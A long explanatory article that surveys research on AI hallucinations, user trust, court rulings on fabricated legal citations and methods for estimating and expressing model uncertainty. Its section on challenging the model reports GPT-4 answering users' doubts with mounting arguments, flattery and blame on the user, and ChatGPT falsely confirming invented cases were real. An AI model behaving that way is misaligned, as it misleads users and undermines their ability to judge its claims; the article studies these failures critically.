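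Trust averaged 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5 when a severe error came last, and 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant said the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Everyone who saw a mistake saw the system get 13 of 14 images right, so people were judging more than accuracy. This is sensible, since a system that rarely fails can still be unsuitable if its failures are disastrous.

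Some people who saw an error on the first image said that the correct results afterwards had won back their trust. Those who saw one on the last image got no correct results after it and rated their trust immediately. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a lasting effect of late errors from the effect of a fresh memory. Freel and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on robots is mixed. One study found that severe errors did more harm when they came at the start.

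The timing result is also less firm than the averages suggest. All the significant differences between individual conditions were in the military setting, and each of the 16 combinations had only about 23 people. When the researchers excluded participants who had seen no error, severity and timing each still had an effect, but the evidence that late errors are especially harmful when severe weakened (p = 0.08).

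### What users say about their own trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their own experience with ChatGPT, whereas laboratory studies show participants errors that researchers have planted. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used mainly open questions. Of those who used tools like ChatGPT, 68% said they had come across hallucinations and 14% weren't sure.

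When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of participants reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context rather than to distrust everything. Many participants' comments support this. One used ChatGPT less as a source of information and went back to Google, while another had become "a bit suspicious" but used it as much as before. A quarter said they decided whether to check an answer based on what would happen if it were wrong.

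Even so, about half reported losing some trust, and for a few the loss was sweeping. After seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, one person wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. This reaction also shows a problem with the method, because the survey caused some of the distrust it recorded.

Self-report shows how people understand their own habits, including distinctions a researcher might not have thought to test. It can't show that their trust is well calibrated, because that requires comparing it with how often ChatGPT was right in each person's use. It also doesn't establish what people actually do. In the survey, 38% said they always verify what they receive, but some of them also described accepting summaries without checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a separate EY survey in which only 27% of people in Germany regularly verified AI content.

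One participant said they trusted information from ChatGPT completely when errors were acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Higher stakes make users need more confidence before they accept an answer, but they don't make ChatGPT less accurate. Some of the "context-dependent trust" in the survey may therefore reflect a stricter standard for accepting answers rather than a change in trust.

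### What courts do with the rest of a filing

Courts have had to decide openly what one invention means for the rest of a document. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued the airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief in New York citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and when the court demanded copies, Mata's lawyers supplied text also from ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. He said matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth when Avianca first questioned the cases. He dismissed the lawsuit because Mata had filed it too late.

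Later rulings have treated the rest of the filing differently. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025), a California insurance dispute, about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities didn't exist. The lawyers sent a corrected version that still contained errors. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, threw out every version of the brief, refused the order the lawyers had asked for and made the law firms pay about $31,000. He wrote that the authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked them up.

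Four months later, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. A far larger share of this brief was false, yet the court still considered the appeal. It upheld the judgment against the client and fined the lawyer $10,000.

The difference may be partly due to what each client stood to lose. Rejecting the brief in *Lacey* meant the client lost one request for evidence, while rejecting the appeal in *Noland* would have ended the case because of something the lawyer did. But courts do sometimes end a client's case over the lawyer's conduct. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (February 2026), a lawyer answered questions about false citations with filings that contained more of them. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in the same New York court as Castel, entered a default judgment against his client, so the client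 lost without a trial.

A false citation can also lead people to distrust a lawyer's other work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over false citations in two motions. She also ordered them to send her decision to the clients, opponents and judges in all their other pending cases. This gave people who had not seen a false citation a reason to check the lawyers' work.

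These rulings are an imperfect guide to how readers should treat AI answers. A court punishes lawyers partly to deter others, so rejecting a brief doesn't mean the judge believes everything in it is false. Judges can also look up the law themselves, remove the invented cases and assess what is left. Someone who asked an assistant about an unfamiliar subject may be unable to do this without redoing the research.

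### Challenging the model

A simpler response to a suspicious claim is to ask the assistant about it. One of Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it said yes. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and it said they were also real and could be found in reputable legal databases. He was right to doubt the other cases, but he checked them with the same system that had invented them.

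*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and others, describes the same problem over longer conversations. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh's MIT Sloan article on the study, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 of them tried to validate the model's output, and the researchers classified the persuasive techniques in its replies.

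When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more figures and arguments for it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same recommendation. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". In one reply, GPT-4 apologised "for the confusion" and then suggested that the user had not provided any financial data.

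Reports of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives 244 consultants, while Walsh gives 72. Walsh may be counting only those in a larger group who challenged the model. The 4,339 prompts Walsh reports would average about 60 per person for 72 people or 18 for 244.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, defending a recommendation isn't a fault. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by an overlapping team, appears to use the same task, and it defines a correct answer. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach that answer than those without. This weakens Downes's second objection but not his first. The pattern may also be partly due to consultants with worse recommendations having more reason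 to keep asking.

Assistants can also give in too easily. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions the familiar reply in which a chatbot agrees that it was wrong and then makes another error. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) examines how five models respond to three ways of challenging their answers, including misleading challenges, and concludes that users can't expect them all to behave alike. In one example, DeepSeek flagged a problem with a question, answered it incorrectly anyway, and corrected itself only after the user objected.

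When a user challenges a claim, a firm reply from the model may be only a weak sign that the claim is correct. Suppose a model stands by 70% of its correct claims and 60% of its incorrect ones. If a claim had an 80% chance of being correct before the challenge, a firm reply raises this only to about 82%. A user who takes the firmness as confirmation will become much more confident than that. A model that gives in as readily when it is right as when it is wrong may lead the user to reject a true claim.

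The consultants' study recommends checking facts outside the conversation and suggests that companies use separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. Such systems may find some kinds of error more easily than others. When Park and colleagues gave their edited explanations to AI models, the models were good at catching contradictions and invented details but, like the human participants, much worse at noticing a missing step.

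## Estimating how reliable each claim is

A model's defence of a claim is weak evidence that the claim is correct, but developers can get better evidence from the model in other ways. They need this evidence to mark confidence honestly. The main methods require no outside source. They use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, its reply when asked whether a claim is true, the agreement between several of its answers, or the numbers it computes internally.

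### Word probabilities and direct questions

To choose each word, a model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. The cheapest estimate of reliability averages the logarithms of these probabilities over a claim:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_i$ is the $i$-th of the claim's $N$ tokens and $s_{<i}$ is the text before it. A low average means the model gave much of its probability to other words. The calculation needs no further text from the model, but it needs the probabilities, which companies don't always release.

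An answer's low probability may reflect uncertainty about the fact or only about the phrasing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris". If the model splits its probability evenly between the two, each gets only 50%, although the model is not uncertain about the city.

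Another method, called P(True), is to ask the model whether its claim is true and use the probability it gives to "True" as the score. This score doesn't depend on the phrasing of the original answer, but the model may approve nearly everything it wrote. In *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted "True" for 93.8% of claims, and the AUC was 0.526, barely above chance. Steyvers and colleagues got an AUC of 0.781 by asking GPT-4o mini a similar question about its short trivia answers, so the method's value seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

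### Agreement across repeated samples

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The answers should agree if it has learned the fact well, but may differ if it is guessing. In the simplest version of this idea, Kalai and colleagues had models abstain if two answers disagreed.

Farquhar and colleagues' *semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning varies across several answers to the same question. It is meant to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D.

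The method has three steps. The model first answers the question several times. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, a formula measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

$P(C_i \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ belongs to meaning group $C_i$. If the word probabilities aren't available, we can use the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

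Suppose that seven of ten answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names a different protein. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The 0.80 describes the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the assistant shows the user an answer from the group of seven or the one that stands alone. It also isn't a probability of error. An even split between two meanings gives a lower value, 0.69, even though each meaning then has only five of the ten answers, compared with seven for the most common meaning here.

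Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Its average AUC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treats different wordings as different answers and 0.698 for P(True). The models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old. They answered without documents because their accuracy with documents was too high to study confabulation. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the method's lead over it may be smaller for current models.

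The method can put compatible answers in different groups. When LLaMA 2 dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method separated these answers and predicted a confabulation. More seriously, a model trained on a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, and semantic entropy will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method does not guarantee factuality.

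Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write ten answers to deliver one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples by using Bayesian statistics to estimate how the answers' meanings are distributed.

### One score for many claims

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single claim. If a long answer gets only one score, the reader has to accept or reject all of it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The date should be 1903. A method that scores the whole sentence gives it an uncertainty of 0.52, which doesn't show which part is wrong. With separate scores of 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901", the reader would know to check the date.

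The same is true of the earlier answer with 16 correct claims and 4 invented ones. Even a perfectly accurate score for the whole answer could only show that something in it is wrong. The reader who loses 9 points for each invented claim would still have to reject all 20, because one score can't rank the claims.

When a model writes a long answer again, the two versions are hard to compare, because one version of a biography may cover the person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over a claim's questions. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

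*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a simpler adaptation, which compares each claim with 25 further answers to the original prompt. Each answer can support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and the score is the entropy over these three groups. Because entropy measures only how much the answers disagree with each other, the score would be zero whether all 25 supported the claim or all 25 contradicted it. All 25 could contradict it if the original answer contained an unlikely slip, and the share of contradicting answers would then be a better warning.

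### Reading the model's internal states

As a model writes, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small program trained on labelled examples to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a claim is wrong. It can score an answer without the model generating more text. Because a probe needs access to the hidden states, outsiders can't build one for a model they can reach only through a chat window.

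A probe may also learn patterns that hold only for the questions it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict from the final hidden state whether an answer was correct. Its average AUC was 0.687, and it performed worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions.

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and Northeastern University published a more elaborate probe, SpanUQ. It reads three layers of the model, finds the passages that make separate claims and gives each an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. It has about 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), compared with 14.8 billion in Qwen3-14B, and adds less than 3% to the time the model takes. The useful information was strongest in layers 20 to 26 of Qwen's 40 and weaker near the end, where the researchers suggest the model specialises in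 predicting the next word.

To create training labels, they had the model answer about 20,000 prompts, then answer each one 20 more times. Claude Opus 4.6 split the original answer into claims and judged whether each of the 20 samples supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is the contradiction rate among the samples that took a position:

$$u^* = \frac{n_{\text{contradict}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{contradict}}}$$

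If 12 samples support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, the label is 3/15, or 0.2. This calculation uses no outside facts, so SpanUQ learns to predict whether the model would contradict itself, not whether the claim is true.

Its AUC of 0.908 to 0.944 across five models also measures success at predicting these labels. For a test against the truth, five people who had not worked on the project judged 2,000 claims from Qwen3-14B, using an outside source for each. They found 18.6% of the claims false. The last column below shows how many of the remaining claims were false after each method had removed the fifth it rated most uncertain:

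| Method | AUC against sampling labels | False claims among the 80% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at random | 0.5 | 18.6% |
| P(True) | 0.526 | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated on request, 0–100 | 0.593 | 16.4% |
| Agreement across ten samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.808 | 16.1% |
| Word probabilities | 0.603 | 15.2% |
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 10.5% |

SelfCheckGPT does much better in the first column than in the second, probably in part because the first column's labels, like SelfCheckGPT's scores, come from comparing samples. The comparison also puts every method except SpanUQ and word probabilities at a disadvantage, because the others gave one score to the whole answer. SpanUQ's lead in the last column therefore comes both from better estimates and from scoring smaller parts of the answer.

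The improvement from 18.6% to 10.5% is substantial, but the two percentages imply that about 49% of the claims SpanUQ removed were correct.

If the model repeats an invented claim in every sample, the claim gets a label of 0, so the probe learns to treat it as safe. Human judgements of 2,000 claims give an idea of how common this is. Of these claims, 1,562 had labels below 0.2, and 5.8% of those were false. That is about 91 claims, or a quarter of all the false ones. Zhang and colleagues hope that hidden states may reveal doubt that the samples do not, but even among the 40% of claims that SpanUQ rated most certain, 6.3% were false.

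### Removing claims to meet a target

A score doesn't determine how doubtful a claim must be before the system should remove it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a limit on future errors. Their method works with any score:

1. Collect answers to questions like those the system will face. Split the answers into claims and have people label each claim true or false.
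2. Score every claim. Their best practical score counts how many of five further answers contain the same claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the claims score 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the one scoring 3 is false, the threshold must be above 3. The true claim that scores 2 goes too.
4. Sort these thresholds and choose one high enough for the desired share of answers.
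5. Split and score each new answer, remove the claims below the chosen threshold and have a model join the rest into readable text.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers and the target is 80%. The method uses the eighth-lowest threshold. A tenth answer of the same kind is equally likely to need the lowest of the ten thresholds, the second-lowest or any other. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of needing no more than the eighth. For $n$ labelled answers and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the method uses the threshold with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the guarantee is

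$$P(\text{every claim kept is correct}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee covers the whole filtered answer, so it is useful to a reader who needs every claim to be right. With a target of 80%, one filtered answer in five may still contain an error. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. The share of answers without errors could be 95% for questions about capitals and 50% for questions about obscure politicians, and the reader couldn't tell from the output which rate applied. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, because an empty answer counts as correct, but the system would have to remove far more text.

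Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections, and did the labelling themselves. For biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from 25–30% to about 80%. For real Google queries, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and for mathematics problems, removing only about a tenth produced a similar gain. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date and place of birth and his three supposed award nominations, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

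The results varied because there were so few questions. When the researchers repeatedly split each collection in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. A developer who labels 25 answers and aims for 80% fully correct could easily get 70%.

Removing claims can also damage an argument. In a calculation, every remaining step may be true even though a step that connects them is missing. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains, Mohri and Hashimoto's standard requires only that the truth implies each remaining claim. The 2025 paper extends their method to reasoning, where the steps also have to fit together.

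### Keeping more text and testing the guarantee

Much of the loss comes from using one threshold for everything and setting it by the highest-scoring false claim in each answer. A single overrated false claim can then cause many true claims to be discarded. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACI, a system that changes both. MACI ranks claims by their estimated chance of being correct and multiplies these chances, keeping claims while the product stays above a threshold. If the chances are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74. With a threshold of 0.9, MACI would keep the first three claims.

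If the estimates were exact and their errors independent, the product would be the chance that all the kept claims are correct. Neither condition holds in practice, so MACI still uses labelled answers to set the threshold. It sets a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as each type of medical question, and combines scores from several models. The guarantee then holds within each group, so it is somewhat stronger than one that holds only on average across all questions. Groups with few labelled answers get stricter thresholds, so more of their text is removed. Noh and colleagues report that MACI met its targets and kept substantially more claims than earlier methods.

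No version of the guarantee holds once the system produces a different kind of answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, using systems that answer from a supplied reference text. When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. A company that updates its model would therefore need new labelled answers before it could offer the same guarantee again.

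Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. As they replaced more claims, the share of fully correct answers fell sharply. When the labelled answers included similar falsehoods, the share returned to its target, but filtering left many more answers empty. The planted falsehoods and the true claims had similar scores, so the system could meet the target only by removing both.

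An empty answer counts as correct, so a system can meet a strict target while being useless. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure how often any of the answer remains, and whether what remains is enough to answer the question. At strict targets, few true claims remained with any of the scores they tried. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search in several stages.

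### Training a model to state its confidence

Instead of adding a separate estimate afterwards, developers can train the model to give a confidence figure with each claim. They then need a rule that rewards honest figures. A *proper scoring rule* is one that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the probability they actually hold. The Brier score is a common example. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $o$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, the penalty is

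$$B = (q - o)^2$$

Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being correct. A model that outputs 70% has an average penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, compared with 0.30 for an output of 100% and 0.25 for 50%. In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the model outputs $q$, the average penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $q = p$. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and the outcome $o$ (1 if the claim is correct, 0 if not) without squaring, it would average 0.30 for an output of 100% and 0.42 for 70%, so training would reward exaggeration.

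The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Of the three readers who judged 100 claims earlier, Ben scores 0.083, Ann 0.160 and Cara 0.189. Cara scores worst because her figures are so far off, although she ranks the claims as well as Ben does. A model trained only to lower its Brier score could end up giving every claim the same 80%, as Ann did, if it couldn't tell its true claims from its false ones.

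A model could also write false claims and mark them 0%, which carries no penalty. Developers can discourage this by giving 1 point for a correct claim and subtracting the Brier penalty. For a claim with probability $p$ of being correct, an honest model then earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ points on average, so it gains from making claims that are likely to be correct as well as from judging them accurately. In long answers, adding up the points would favour padding, because every claim with some chance of being correct raises the expected total, while averaging them would favour short answers made of safe claims.

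Zhang and colleagues' results for long answers, which averaged about 170 words and 16 claims, suggest that such training could improve stated confidence a lot. When the five models were asked for their confidence without special training, its AUC ranged from 0.498 to 0.598, which for some models was no better than chance. SpanUQ, a probe that reads the same models' hidden states, did far better. Its training includes the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, and its calibration error for Qwen3-14B was only 1.3 points. This shows that the models hold information that their stated confidence leaves out, but not that a model trained to state its own confidence would do as well as a probe.

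Both kinds of training also depend on what counts as correct. SpanUQ's 1.3 points measure calibration against labels from the model's own samples. A scoring rule applied to such labels rewards a model for predicting its own consistency, including on claims it always gets wrong. To reward it for predicting the truth, developers have to check claims against something other than its own samples.

### Being sure and having a source

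Chen and colleagues compared two ways to score a claim when a reference text is available. A large language model can rate the claim, or a much smaller model trained to recognise implication can judge whether the text supports it. The small models did as well or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation in one comparison. Large models also scored claims better when given the reference. In mathematics, for example, Qwen3-4B kept more of the true claims with the reference than without it.

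These scores measure whether a text supports a claim, which semantic entropy and SpanUQ do not. If a model invented the 27% effect on memory in every sample, both of those methods would rate it as safe, but comparing it with Illingworth and Jack's paper would show no support for it. The result depends on the text used, however. The claim about bees powering computers would pass if checked against the satirical article, and true details would fail if checked against a short reference that leaves them out. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by assuming that the system had already found a text sufficient to answer the question, but an ordinary assistant has to find that text first.

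Looking up every claim takes time, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using uncertainty scores to choose which ones to check. Based on their human judgements, a system that looked up only the claims with sampling labels of 0.2 or higher would check 438 of the 2,000 and could find about three quarters of the false ones. About 91 false claims would go unchecked because the model had repeated them so consistently that their labels fell below 0.2.

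## Stating confidence in words and numbers

Developers can use an uncertainty score to decide which claims to check, but the score helps readers only if the assistant expresses it as a confidence marker, such as "I'm not sure, but", "85% confident" or a label beside the answer. The marker has to match the score, and readers have to understand the marker and act on it.

### Words that match the model's own uncertainty

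A model expresses its uncertainty *faithfully* when its wording matches its own confidence in the claim. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it could well give a conflicting one. The idea goes back to *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which requires the model to express doubt in the answer itself, not just in a separate score such as "61%".

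Researchers measure faithfulness by comparing two numbers between 0 and 1. The model's internal confidence $C$ is often the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. The decisiveness $D$ is how confident the wording sounds to people, which a language model estimates from examples of human ratings. The score for a claim is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Suppose a model states without hedging that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, but seven of ten further answers contradict this. Then $D$ is 1, $C$ is 0.3 and the score is 0.3. If the model had written "possibly", and readers took that to mean 40%, the score would be 0.9, although the claim would still be false. A model that stated the 27% effect on memory flatly and repeated it in every sample would score a perfect 1. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can correct.

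They prefer this goal to removing every error because models can't separate their true answers from their false ones well enough. In their simulation, with an AUC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%. A model that hedges can keep those answers and let each reader decide what is good enough, instead of leaving the developer to set one threshold for everyone. But a reader who needs 90% certainty still can't use a claim with a 60% chance of being right, so Yona and colleagues go too far when they say that the tradeoff "dissolves".

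### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both cover uncertainty. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. The assistant should take more care when a mistake could do serious harm. The first edition, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

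How often the assistant should hedge under this ranking depends on the gaps between the outcomes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point if stated plainly and 0.5 if hedged, giving no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1 if hedged and −4 if stated plainly. If a claim has probability $q$ of being right, stating it plainly earns $5q - 4$ points on average and hedging it earns $1.5q - 1$. The assistant should state claims plainly when $q$ is above about 86%, hedge between 67% and 86%, and give no answer below that.

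In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is close to the definition of faithfulness. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to fit the evidence, which faithfulness alone doesn't require, and it counts needless caveats and deliberately vague answers as faults. These documents describe what the companies intend, and only measurement can show whether the models behave this way.

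### How well current models do it

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested seven models, most of which write out their reasoning before answering. They scored the wording of each reasoning step and compared it with three estimates of internal confidence, which used the model's hidden states, its word probabilities and repeated samples. The table gives averages for two 2025 models on AIME, a set of mathematics olympiad problems, and HLE, a collection of very difficult expert questions:

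| Model and test | Answers correct | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence: hidden states | Confidence: word probabilities | Confidence: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (8B), AIME | 63% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B), HLE | 6% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 87% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

On HLE, the confidence of the small DeepSeek model's wording roughly matched, on average, the model's own confidence as measured from its samples, yet only 6% of its answers were correct. A reader who judged the answers by their tone would have been badly misled. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between tone and accuracy, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps.

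The three estimates also disagree. QwQ's wording on HLE was too cautious by 28 points when measured against its hidden states, but by only 6 when measured against its word probabilities. A developer who wants to train a model to be faithful therefore has to decide which estimate its wording should match.

Gani and colleagues also averaged the faithfulness score evenly over the range of confidence each model used, because averages can match even when individual steps don't. With confidence estimated from samples, the two models scored 0.66 and 0.67 across all five tests. The measure was adapted from a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, according to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).

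These scores may look better than they are. A model that never hedges gets 0.5 on the older scale, because its score for each claim equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the range from 0 to 1. But a model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would get 0.75, even though its wording wouldn't show readers which claims were more reliable. On Gani and colleagues' version, a constant "probably" could score even higher if the model's confidence stayed within a narrow range. A score of 0.66 is therefore weak evidence that the wording carries any information.

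A model might use a hedge such as "perhaps" consistently, but with a different meaning than people expect. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They estimated each model's confidence from repeated answers, then averaged it across the sentences containing each hedge.

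The averages for different hedges were close together, with a standard deviation of 8% of the mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5. If the mean were 80% confidence, a hedge's average would typically lie within about 6 points of it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 points for GPT-5. The models' confidence ranged from nearly 0 to 1 on most tasks, so the averages weren't close because the models were equally sure of everything.

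The same hedge also reflected different levels of confidence on different tasks. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average confidence to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, the error was 11 points on the same kind of question and 26 points on a different kind. For many models, including GPT-5, a given hedge tended to reflect lower confidence on tasks where the model was less accurate.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but little from whether the hedge is "likely" or "possibly".

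### Training models to hedge

Prompts alone have had mixed results. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that prompts encouraging models to reflect on their own uncertainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. But when Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind on four models, the hedges each model used at different confidence levels became harder to tell apart. Gani and colleagues found that such prompts largely failed to help reasoning models.

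Another approach is to train the model on examples that already contain suitable hedges. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema and others estimate a model's confidence in each claim from repeated answers, add a matching hedge to the text, and train the model on the results. Yona and colleagues point out that with fixed examples, a model that later learns a fact marked as doubtful in its training examples will still hedge it.

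Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separate estimating confidence from putting it into words. They first train a model to give a confidence number with each sentence, rewarding numbers that match its consistency across samples. They also reward correct answers and calibration against the truth, so the model can't score well just by predicting its own mistakes. The model also predicts how closely its numbers match its consistency. Among the answers with closer matches, training gives extra weight to those for which this prediction is accurate. A second model then turns the numbers into hedges that suit the text and the audience.

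According to Liu and colleagues, the extra feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the models stayed as accurate as before. People preferred the resulting hedges to those of the best earlier method in 96% of comparisons on average. They judged qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, but the comparison didn't measure whether the hedges helped anyone avoid a mistake.

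### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied how people respond to hedges. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, half of which were wrong, and all participants could use any other source.

One group saw these answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group saw no AI answers, so how often its answers matched the AI's shows how often people would reach the same answer by themselves.

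| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

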